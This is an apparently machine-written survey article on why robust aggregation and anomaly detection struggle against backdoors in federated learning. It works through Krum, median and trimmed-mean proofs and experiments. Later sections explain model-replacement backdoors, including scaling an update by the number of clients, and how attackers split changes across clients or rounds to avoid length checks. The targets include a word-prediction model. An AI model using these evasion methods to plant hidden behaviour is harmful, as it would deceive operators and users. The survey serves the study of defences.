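# Why Byzantine-robust aggregation and anomaly detection are hard to apply against backdoors in federated learning

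## Federated learning, backdoors and the two families of defence

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves the clients that hold it, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to upload. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google has since used it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple has used it in the classifier that detects "Hey Siri".

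The server receives no training data and cannot check how a client produced its model update. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send an update that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in the shared model. The server can defend against this in two general ways. It can replace the plain average with a rule that limits how far a few bad updates can shift the result, or it can look for suspicious updates and drop them.

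### A training round

At the start of each round, the server samples clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its local data for a few passes and returns the client update, which is the difference between its local model and the global model. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and starts again with a new sample. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone may report for training only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.

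The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

G′ = G + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

G is the current global model, a long list of weights, and G′ is the next one. Δᵢ is the update from client i, and m is the number of clients in the round. The server learning rate η sets how far the global model moves in the direction of the average update. At η = 1, the average of the local models replaces the global model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) divide the sum of the updates by the total number of clients n instead of by m, so full replacement happens at η = n/m in their notation. With 100 clients, ten per round and their η set to 1, each update enters the global model with a weight of one hundredth.

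FedAvg starts all clients in a round from the same weights because averaging the weights of models with different starting points can produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random weights and found that their average performed badly. When both models started from the same random weights, their average did better on the full dataset than either model alone.

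The original FedAvg also weighted each client by the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers on backdoors use equal weights instead, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating how much data it holds.

### Clients with different data

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each client's examples look like a random draw from one common pool. Federated data are usually non-i.i.d. Suppose two phones help to train an image classifier. One belongs to a dog breeder and holds 400 pictures of dogs and almost none of vehicles; the other belongs to a lorry driver, and the proportions are reversed. Training on the breeder's phone improves the model on dogs but can make it worse on lorries, while training on the driver's phone does the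 opposite. Both clients are honest, but their updates point in different directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe this as normal, because local models overfit their small datasets and differ markedly from one another, and averaging evens out the differences.

Avent and colleagues note that, besides class shares, clients also differ in the inputs themselves (two people write the same word with a different slant), in the amount of data, and in the label they give to the same input. Differences in labels make backdoors harder to detect, because a user who always finishes a certain phrase with an unusual word supplies the same kind of training signal as an attacker who wants the keyboard to suggest that word to everybody.

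Researchers mostly have to create such differences artificially from public datasets like CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one; its parameter α controls how unequal the shares are. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, give an example with five clients. For one class, the draw might be 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03, so the second client gets 52% of that class and the fifth gets 3%. The experimenter repeats the draw for every class. Others instead draw the class shares for each client, which keeps the datasets equal in size and, with many clients, produces nearly the same mixtures.

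For ten equally common classes, the formulas of the distribution give these averages:

| α | Chance that two random examples from one client belong to the same class | Classes, out of ten, that each make up less than 1% of a client's data |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. data | 10% | none |
| 0.9 | 19% | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 2 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 6 |

At α = 0.9 a client has examples of most classes in uneven amounts, while at α = 0.1 one or two classes typically make up most of its data. Values of α are not always comparable between papers. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divide α among the classes, so with ten classes their α = 1 corresponds to α = 0.1 in the table.

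Hsu and colleagues also measured the effect of skew without an attacker. In their most skewed splits of CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg reached an accuracy of 30.1%. Adding momentum at the server, which carries part of the movement of earlier rounds into the current one, raised that to 76.9%. Honest updates can therefore differ enough to severely reduce a model's accuracy, and a defence has to find the malicious update among them.

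Nguyen and colleagues class α of 0.1 or less as extreme and values from about 0.3 to 1 as moderate. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the backdoor papers they compared, mostly the last two, so much of the evidence comes from moderate skew. Nguyen and colleagues add that any fixed α tends to make training smoother than in real deployments, because it leaves out the few clients with huge datasets, the many with tiny ones, and clients that come and go. They prefer natural splits such as FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer. Their warning is about ordinary accuracy, but it plausibly extends to defences that rely on clients being similar.

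### What a backdoor is, and who can measure it

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. Inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger, get an output the attacker chose, while the model handles all other inputs normally. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The trigger here is a feature of the scene, so any green car activates the backdoor and nobody has to alter the photograph. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call such backdoors semantic. A pixel-pattern backdoor instead responds to a small mark that the attacker must add to the image when the model is used. Text models can have backdoors too. For example, a keyboard might complete a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose.

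An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy for everyone or to stop training from converging. If it succeeds, accuracy falls on any reasonable test set, so the operator can detect the attack and withhold the model or go back to an earlier version. A backdoor attacker, however, needs the model to be good enough for the operator to ship. Avent and colleagues caution that there is no sharp line between the two, since a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every input is in effect an untargeted attack. In the cases that matter here, the trigger is rare.

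Experiments on backdoors report two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of backdoor inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) calls the ASR backdoor accuracy and defines it as the fraction of inputs in a backdoor set X\* that the model f assigns the target label y. A successful attack has a high ASR and leaves main-task accuracy almost unchanged.

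A defender cannot compute the ASR, because doing so requires X\*, and only the attacker knows what belongs in it. Researchers can report the ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves. The operator of a real system would have to guess whether the trigger is a car colour, a patch of pixels or a phrase, and which colour, patch or phrase it is.

The server cannot rely on main-task accuracy to detect a backdoor. If one test image in a thousand shows a green car, a backdoor that misclassifies every green car lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between rounds. The server may also lack a test set that resembles the clients' data, since the reason for using federated learning was to avoid collecting such data.

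### Robust rules and anomaly detectors

Both families of defence work from the updates that clients send. The older one, Byzantine-robust aggregation, comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine is one that may output anything. In federated learning, a Byzantine client may be a phone with a faulty memory chip or an attacker, and the defender assumes the worst case.

FedAvg has no protection against such a client, because a single large enough value can dominate an average. If four clients report 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a fifth reports 1,000, the average is 202 but the median is 3. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something that behaves more like the median, so the result stays close to the honest updates as long as the Byzantine clients are few. Some rules take the median of each weight separately, while Krum picks an update that lies close to its neighbours.

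The proofs for these rules hold only if the honest updates are similar enough that "close to the honest updates" describes a small region. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, the proofs guarantee convergence, and a model with a backdoor may still have converged.

An anomaly detector scores each update, for instance by its length, its direction or its distance from the others, and the server drops the unusual ones or gives them less weight. Some detectors examine the behaviour of a whole model instead of the numbers in an update. The harm a detector does depends largely on its false positive rate, the share of honest updates (or clean models) that it wrongly flags. With 1,000 phones in a round and a rate of 5%, the server discards about 50 honest updates each round, whether or not an attack is under way. Those 50 are unlikely to be a random selection, because a detector that looks for unusual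 updates tends to flag clients with unusual data, which may be the data the model lacks.

The two families sometimes overlap, since an aggregation rule that ignores distant updates has in effect detected them. Dao and colleagues classify a defence as anomaly detection if it filters updates before aggregation, and as robust aggregation if it changes the aggregation itself. They count nine of the 17 defences in their benchmark as robust aggregation and six as anomaly detection.

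### Phones and institutions

How much harm a mistake does depends on who the clients are. Researchers distinguish cross-device federations, made up of phones or similar devices, from cross-silo federations, in which each client is an organisation. Avent and colleagues put the size of a cross-silo federation at 2 to 100 clients and that of a cross-device federation at up to ten billion.

A phone will probably take part in training a given model only once, and the server generally keeps no identifier for it, so a detector has no past updates to judge it by. A defence that compares every pair of updates also needs far more computation with phones, since it makes 45 comparisons for ten hospitals and about 12.5 million for 5,000 phones, and each comparison may cover millions of weights. But one compromised phone among millions may have little effect on the model, and so may wrongly excluding one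 honest phone, unless the detector repeatedly excludes phones whose owners share a rare dialect.

Hospitals or banks in a federation know each other by name and usually take part in every round. Members can therefore build a track record, but a malicious member can also attack every round, and Avent and colleagues note that one such client could have an enormous impact. A false positive that excludes one of ten hospitals removes all of that hospital's patients from the training data, perhaps including the only ones with a certain condition.

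Institutions have protections that phones lack. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects and heard that a central coordinator and legal contracts help establish trust between members. They also found that adoption among organisations remains limited, and that the most prominent systems in production run on devices. Operators therefore have the most deployment experience in the setting where they know least about each client.

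### The question

Robust rules and most detectors need honest updates to resemble one another so that a malicious update stands out. Non-i.i.d. data make honest updates less alike. Most of these defences also need the server to read each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, prevents this. Operators have a good reason to use it, because an update can leak information about the data it was computed from.

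Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded from this that Byzantine-tolerant methods rest on assumptions that are plainly false in federated learning, and Andreina and colleagues largely agreed. Avent and colleagues were less categorical. They cited proofs that some robust rules work under suitable assumptions, even in federated settings, but also experiments in which several such rules did little against poisoned updates. The disagreement is partly about how closely clients must resemble one another for a defence to work, how closely real clients do, and how much accuracy or privacy an operator will give up to make up the difference.

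## Krum, the median and the trimmed mean when clients hold different data

Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are among the most widely used robust aggregation rules. Each has a proof of robustness that assumes honest updates are similar enough and malicious ones few enough. The main assumption is that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. When they do not, the rules can discard an honest client's update and keep an attacker's, and no aggregation rule can avoid such mistakes entirely.

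As before, m is the number of client updates in a round and Δᵢ is the update from client i. Of the m clients, f are Byzantine. The server does not know f and has to assume a value. Most of the proofs assume a simpler kind of training in which each client takes no local steps and sends a single gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights increases the model's error fastest. These proofs apply only approximately to FedAvg.

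### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum after showing that no average, weighted or unweighted, withstands even one attacker. If the server takes an unweighted average of m updates, an attacker who knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector U by sending m·U minus the sum of the others.

The server could instead select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one attacker but not against two who cooperate. One sends an extreme update that moves the average of all updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average, which has the smallest total squared distance of any point. The server could also search for the m − f updates that lie closest together, but with m = 100 and f = 10 it would have to check about 17 trillion groups.

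Krum avoids both problems by comparing each update only with its nearest neighbours:

1. For each update Δᵢ, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the m − f − 2 smallest of these distances, which gives the score s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², where j runs over the nearest neighbours of i.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards the rest.

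Multi-Krum averages q updates, which wastes less of the clients' work. In the original version, the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has q winners. The proof requires m − q > 2f + 2, so with seven updates and f = 1 it covers at most two winners. Scoring the updates once and averaging the q best takes less computation, but Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this is safe. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slightly altered version, which counts one more neighbour in each score and allows q to be as large as m − f.

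### The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

The other two rules treat each weight of the model separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. If Δᵢ[j] is the change that client i proposes for weight j, the median rule sets the change of that weight to

median(Δ₁[j], Δ₂[j], …, Δₘ[j]).

The trimmed mean sorts the same m values, removes the largest βm and the smallest βm, and averages the (1 − 2β)m that remain. The operator must choose a β at least as large as the share of Byzantine clients, while the median has no such setting. Neither rule computes the distances between all pairs of updates, so both need much less computation than Krum in rounds with many clients.

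The rules work well in the setting they were designed for. Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST handwritten digits at random among 40 machines and had two of them train on false labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. The accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

They also proved how small the error can be. Suppose each client holds k examples and a share b of the clients is Byzantine. Even for well-behaved problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

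b/√k + 1/√(km).

The trimmed mean achieves this up to logarithmic factors, and the median does too if k is at least about as large as m. The term b/√k is the damage the attackers can do. It shrinks as clients collect more data, because honest gradients computed from larger samples of the same pool agree more closely, so an attacker can deviate less without standing out. If clients draw from different pools, their gradients continue to disagree however much data they collect. For example, if a dog breeder's phone holds ten times as many photographs, they represent dogs more accurately but still include no lorries.

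These error rates also depend on the shape of the noise in the gradients. Yin and colleagues assume for the median that the noise is not too lopsided, and for the trimmed mean that extreme values are very rare. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the worst case when only the spread of the gradients in each direction is limited. The error of both rules can then be √d times the best possible error, where d is the number of weights, so it can be 1,000 times as large for a model with a million weights.

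### What the proofs guarantee

Krum's proof has three conditions. The round must satisfy 2f + 2 < m, the honest gradients must be independent draws from one distribution, and they must be accurate. If g is the true gradient and D is the typical distance of an honest gradient from it, accuracy means η · D < ‖g‖, with

η² = 2 · (m − f + [f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)] / (m − 2f − 2)).

For m = 100 and f = 10, η is about 21, so honest gradients must typically differ from the true gradient by less than a twentieth of its length. Under these conditions, the gradient Krum selects points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, and training eventually reaches a region where the true gradient is small. There, the noise is no longer small relative to the gradient, and Blanchard and colleagues note that attackers can exploit it to bias Krum's choice. A model near the end of its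 training is typically in such a region.

The proof does not require Krum to choose an honest update. Its hardest part covers rounds in which Krum chooses a Byzantine update, and shows only that this update cannot be far from the true gradient, because otherwise its score would be higher than an honest client's.

The guarantees for all three rules concern the model's average error on honest data. If no honest client holds a picture with the trigger, this average does not depend on what the model does with such pictures, so training can still converge to a model with a backdoor. Ruling out a backdoor would require showing that every update with a backdoor lies far from the honest ones, and none of the proofs behind these guarantees does so.

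### Seven clients, one of them with rare data

Suppose a model has a single weight and seven clients send updates. Five honest clients with ordinary data send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. A sixth honest client, perhaps the only hospital in the federation that treats a certain disease, sends 4.0. The attacker sends 1.2. With f = 1, each Krum score adds up the squared distances to the 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours:

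- attacker: 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.10
- rare client: 2.8² + 2.9² + 2.9² + 3.0² ≈ 33.7

The ordinary clients score 0.03 or 0.10, so if Multi-Krum averages the six best updates, it drops the honest hospital and keeps the attacker. Counting a fifth neighbour, as Farhadkhani and colleagues do, changes the scores to 0.19 and 42.7, but the outcome is the same.

Ideally, the server would compute 1.52, the average of the six honest updates. The table shows what each rule returns for this attacker and for a crude one who sends 1,000.

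| Rule | Attacker sends 1.2 | Attacker sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.47 | 144.2 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, six updates | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.08 | 1.64 |

The robust rules clearly help against the crude attacker, and Multi-Krum recovers the honest average exactly. The plain average comes closest to the honest average when the attacker is careful, because every robust rule gives the hospital's update little or no influence. An attacker at 1.2 does little harm to a model with one weight, but in a real model the distance adds up differences over millions of weights, so an update can be close to the others in total and still change a few weights a lot.

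### Choosing f when the server samples clients

Krum and the trimmed mean both need a value for f, and even an operator who knows how many clients are malicious overall does not know how many are in a given round. Take a federation of 100 clients, ten of them malicious, from which the server samples ten per round. An average round has one malicious client. The probability of exactly x is

P(x) = C(10, x) · C(90, 10 − x) / C(100, 10),

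where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With ten updates, Krum's condition 2f + 2 < m allows f to be at most 3. More than three malicious clients appear in about 0.8% of rounds. In a training run of 300 rounds, that is two to three rounds without any guarantee, and the chance of at least one such round is about 92%. Meanwhile a third of all rounds contain no malicious client, so the server discards honest updates in them for nothing.

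The problem shrinks as rounds get larger. If the server samples 1,000 phones from a large population in which 10% are malicious, the number of malicious phones in a round is nearly always between 70 and 130 and almost never exceeds 300. But small rounds are common in experiments, and they also occur in federations of institutions that don't use every member in every round.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when the server assumes the wrong number of Byzantine clients. If the server assumes too few, an aggregation rule's error can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's trimmed-mean example, two attackers send 1,000 and the server trims one value from each end, so one of the two extreme values goes into the average.

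If f̂ is high enough, the best achievable bound on the squared error is proportional to

f̂ / (m − f − f̂).

With ten updates and one attacker, this is 1/8 for f̂ = 1 and 1/2 for f̂ = 3. An operator who sets f̂ = 3 to guard against unlucky samples accepts a bound four times as large in a typical round. The analysis covers attacks on the model's general accuracy, not backdoors, but a backdoor attacker benefits in the same way when f̂ is too low, because the malicious updates in excess of f̂ get through. The coordinate-wise median avoids this choice because it needs no f̂, but it still fails when half or more of the updates are malicious.

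### Why an unusual client can look like an attacker

These rules can fail without any attacker when honest clients hold different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which about half the clients hold the value +1 and the other half −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1 because no client's value is near the average. The two values could represent a breeder's phone and a driver's, and a rule that selects a typical client would reflect only one of them.

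Karimireddy and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with 20 honest clients, whose data they split by class after making some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. According to them, accuracy below 90% on this dataset means the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. On i.i.d. data, both rules came within about a percentage point of plain averaging.

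An attacker can make this worse without sending suspicious updates. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client's update and so give that client's data too much influence. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and non-i.i.d. data, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum, compared with 92.7% for the plain average. No filter that looks at a round's updates can remove the copies without also removing the honest client's update.

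When honest clients hold different data, no aggregation rule can always recover the average of their updates. Suppose ten clients send updates, one of them malicious, and the server receives nine zeros and a single 9. The honest average is 0 if the attacker sent the 9, and 9/9 = 1 if the attacker sent one of the zeros. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so whatever it computes is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Longer training or a cleverer rule does not help, because the updates lack the information needed to identify the attacker.

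Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general lower bound. Let δ be the share of Byzantine clients and ζ² the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. For any algorithm, the squared gradient of the final model is in some cases at least of the order of δζ², so training stops short of the best model. The bound is zero if there are no Byzantine clients or if all honest clients have the same gradient.

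Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, objected that a fixed limit on ζ² does not hold even for simple tasks such as fitting a straight line, where the gradients of two clients can drift apart without end as the weights grow. They let the limit grow with the overall gradient:

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over honest clients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖².

Here gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i and g the mean honest gradient. G measures the disagreement that remains when the model is already as good as it can be for the honest clients together, and B measures how much more they disagree when the model is far from that point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee unless

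f/m < 1 / (2 + B²).

Statisticians call the largest share of bad data that a method can withstand its breakdown point. For clients with identical data, B is 0 and the breakdown point is the familiar one half. It falls to a quarter at B² = 2 and to a tenth at B² = 8. Below the breakdown point, the error that no algorithm can avoid is proportional to

G² · f / (m − (2 + B²)f).

With 100 clients and B² = 2, the fraction is 0.17 for 10 attackers, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24.

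The proof again uses two possible sets of honest clients that the server cannot tell apart. A few clients have their lowest loss at one set of weights, equally many at another, and the loss of the rest differs little between the two. If B is large enough relative to the share of attackers, the two sets of weights can lie arbitrarily far apart without violating the assumption.

However, if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, then G = 0 and the unavoidable error vanishes. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, as long as there are few enough of them for the given B. The honest gradients all shrink towards zero as the model improves, so an update that is still large late in training stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that modern networks typically meet this condition because they have more than enough weights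 to fit all the data. The condition cannot hold when two clients label the same input differently, as when users finish the same phrase with different words. Meeting it also gives no direct protection against a backdoor, because a network that can fit every honest client's data may be able to fit the attacker's examples as well.

### Bucketing, mixing and momentum

On non-i.i.d. data, the classical rules do much worse than the lower bounds require. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which makes the inputs to these rules more alike. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and applies Krum or a median to the averages. With s = 2, averaging halves the variance between honest inputs, and the extra computation is negligible.

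With s = 2, the test accuracies in the two MNIST experiments changed as follows. The geometric median in the last row is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
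| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Bucketing lowers the tolerance for attackers, because one malicious update contaminates its whole group. If 20% of the updates are malicious, up to 40% of the pairs can contain one. The proof for Krum with bucketing allows less than 25%, which may partly explain why Krum recovers least under the mimic attack. Bucketing also makes a malicious update less conspicuous, because averaging it with an ordinary one roughly halves its distance from the rest.

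Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, criticise bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers over many groups. Bucketing also failed against current attacks in their experiments. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its m − f nearest neighbours, itself included, and then applies a standard rule. This involves no shuffling, but the server has to compare all pairs of updates, as with Krum.

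They measure a rule by a coefficient κ, the smallest number for which

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

holds whatever the attackers send. No rule can have a κ below f/(m − 2f). With 100 clients and 5 attackers this minimum is 0.06. The trimmed mean comes close to it, up to a constant factor, but the κ of Krum and the median is about 1 however few attackers there are. Mixing brings Krum and the median down to the same order as the minimum.

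Even the best possible κ does not protect a rare client. In the example with seven updates, mixing turns 4.0 into 1.57 and each of the other six values into 1.05. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 1.05, which is 0.47 away from the honest average of 1.52. The variance of the six honest updates is 1.24 and the minimum κ is 1/5, so the best guarantee possible for any rule here allows an error of √(1.24/5), or about 0.50. The error of 0.47 is within that limit, so a rule can be optimal in theory and still ignore the hospital's update.

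The third repair, momentum, reduces the noise within each client. A client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of its latest one. With the usual setting of 0.9, the average covers about ten gradients. This works against attacks that add a slight bias every round, which is hidden by the random variation between small batches of data but builds up over time. Momentum does not reduce permanent differences between clients, so Karimireddy and colleagues combine it with bucketing. Each client must also keep its running average between rounds, so momentum does not help with phones that take part only once.

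### Eight rules under five attacks

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared eight rules under identical conditions. They simulated 20 clients and trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the runs with an attack, five of the clients were malicious. The data were either i.i.d. or skewed with a Dirichlet α of 0.1. All clients took part in every round, because random sampling would sometimes have produced a malicious majority.

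The attacks were random noise, false labels, reversed gradients, small biases hidden within the normal variation, and inner product manipulation, in which the attackers send the average honest update multiplied by −ε. At ε = 0.5, the five attackers only shrink the plain average to 62.5% of the length of the average honest update. At ε = 100, they reverse its direction and make it about 24 times as long as the average honest update. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies with FedAvg. Random guessing scores 10%.

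| Rule | No attack, i.i.d. | No attack, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.5, i.i.d. | ε = 0.5, α = 0.1 | ε = 100, i.i.d. | ε = 100, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.2% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 10.0% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Median | 80.7% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 20.6% | 65.0% | 17.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 30.9% | 61.1% | 18.6% |
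| Clipped clustering | 79.7% | 62.5% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 78.4% | 31.2% |

Clipped clustering, a rule Li and colleagues designed themselves, shortens long updates, sorts all updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group.

On i.i.d. data, the attack at ε = 100 ruins the model under plain averaging, while all four robust rules in the table keep it usable. On skewed data, Krum is less than half as accurate as the plain average even without an attack. When each client sent a single gradient per round instead of training locally, Krum and the median scored exactly 10% on skewed CIFAR-10 with no attacker, and the plain average scored 81%. The mild attack at ε = 0.5 does little harm to the plain average in any setting, but it reduces Krum to guessing and cuts the accuracy of the median and the trimmed mean by more than half on skewed data.

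The trimmed mean probably reduces accuracy more than the columns without an attack show. On MNIST, its accuracy in those columns matches that of the plain average to the hundredth of a percentage point in all four settings, which suggests that Li and colleagues trimmed nothing when they knew that no attacker was present. An operator would not know whether an attacker was present and would have to trim in every round.

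A quarter of the clients is a large share for an attacker to control, and α = 0.1 is at the extreme end of the data skew researchers use. Krum and the median, which collapsed without an attacker in this setting, may therefore not do so on moderately skewed data. The study also measures only general accuracy, so a rule that does well in it may still let a backdoor through.

Li and colleagues tested the rules without bucketing or mixing. Later in 2023, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues tested Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median with mixing. Ten honest clients each held MNIST digits of a single class, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. All four combinations stopped converging once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, although older theory had put the limit at almost half. To pass the one-quarter mark, an attacker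 would need to control more than 250 phones in a round of 1,000, but only three hospitals in a federation of ten.

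## The first backdoor experiments, and why a backdoored update need not stand out

Bagdasaryan and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in July 2018, when research on Byzantine clients, by their account, dealt with untargeted attacks. They showed that one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 100. A server that could read the update would easily notice this, but an attacker with more clients or more time can use much smaller updates, which are harder to stop with a median or a comparison of the updates' directions.

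### One malicious client in one round

The first task was image classification on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet α of 0.9. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars (30 images in CIFAR-10), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave these images only to the attacker, except for three of each kind that they kept for testing.

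The second task was word prediction. The clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the server selected 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

For comparison, they tested ordinary data poisoning, in which malicious clients train on data that includes backdoor examples and submit their updates unscaled. This failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. The scaled update immediately raised the attack success rate (ASR) to almost 100% and left main-task accuracy unchanged. The ASR then declined as honest clients continued to train the model.

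When the attacker could act repeatedly over 100 rounds, controlling 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, about eight users (0.01%) were enough for a mean ASR of 50%, even though the server picks one of so few attackers only about once in 100 rounds. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning needs 400 clients for the same effect, but the figure in its results section is 2.5% of the users, or about 2,080.

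The image results come from a narrow test. The 1,000 test images for each backdoor were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, and no honest client had a picture with the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack also works when honest clients hold similar pictures, but that the backdoor then fades sooner. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, probably for this reason. A backdoor planted early in training soon disappeared, while one planted near convergence tended to last.

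### The arithmetic of model replacement

Take a round with ten equally weighted clients. The attacker has trained a model X that performs the main task and contains the backdoor, and wants X to become the next global model. If the attacker sends the difference X − G, averaging divides it by ten. If the attacker sends ten times the difference, the result is

G′ = G + [10 · (X − G) + sum of the nine honest updates] / 10 = X + (sum of the nine honest updates) / 10.

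Suppose one weight is 0.50 in G and 0.53 in X. The attacker sends an update of 0.30 for this weight, and averaging reduces it to the desired change of 0.03. Blanchard and colleagues considered an attacker who had to know the other updates to control the average exactly. Here the attacker can ignore them because honest updates largely cancel out near the end of training.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. They used a factor of 100 instead of ten because each update had a weight of about one hundredth in both tasks.

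If the backdoored model X is about as far from the global model G as an honest client's model is, the attacker must send an update ten times as long as an honest one to replace G with X in a plain average of ten updates. A server that compares the lengths of updates can drop the attacker's update, or shorten it to the honest length so that only a tenth of the intended change reaches the global model.

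An update's length is a less reliable sign of a backdoor if the server gives more weight to clients for which the model performs poorly. *FUSE* (2026) studies this kind of training, in which a client multiplies its update by its loss raised to a power q. At q = 1, an honest client with a loss of 2.0 scales its update five times as much as one with a loss of 0.4, so a length limit could exclude the clients that the weighting is meant to help.

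Scaling can also make the submitted model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the server might test each model and reject the inaccurate ones, but this would reject some honest models too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested honest clients on CIFAR-10 when the global model was already 91% accurate. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model that was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Comparing the directions of the updates did not help either, because multiplying an update by 100 leaves its direction unchanged, and honest updates were almost at right angles to each other.

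### Why an attacker can avoid a large update

A tenfold update is necessary only if one client has to make the whole change in one round. Several malicious clients can split the change between them. On Reddit data, five attackers among the 100 clients in a round achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% with updates of normal length.

An attacker can also spread the change over many rounds. In the example with ten clients, if the attacker sends an unscaled change of 0.03 every round, the weight moves by 0.003 per round and reaches the target after ten rounds, provided honest clients undo none of the shift. If they undo 5% of the accumulated shift per round, it can grow to 0.003/0.05 = 0.06, twice what the attacker wanted. If they undo half of it per round, the shift stops at 0.006. A backdoor therefore builds up most easily when honest data contain nothing like the trigger, because training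 on such data undoes little of the shift.

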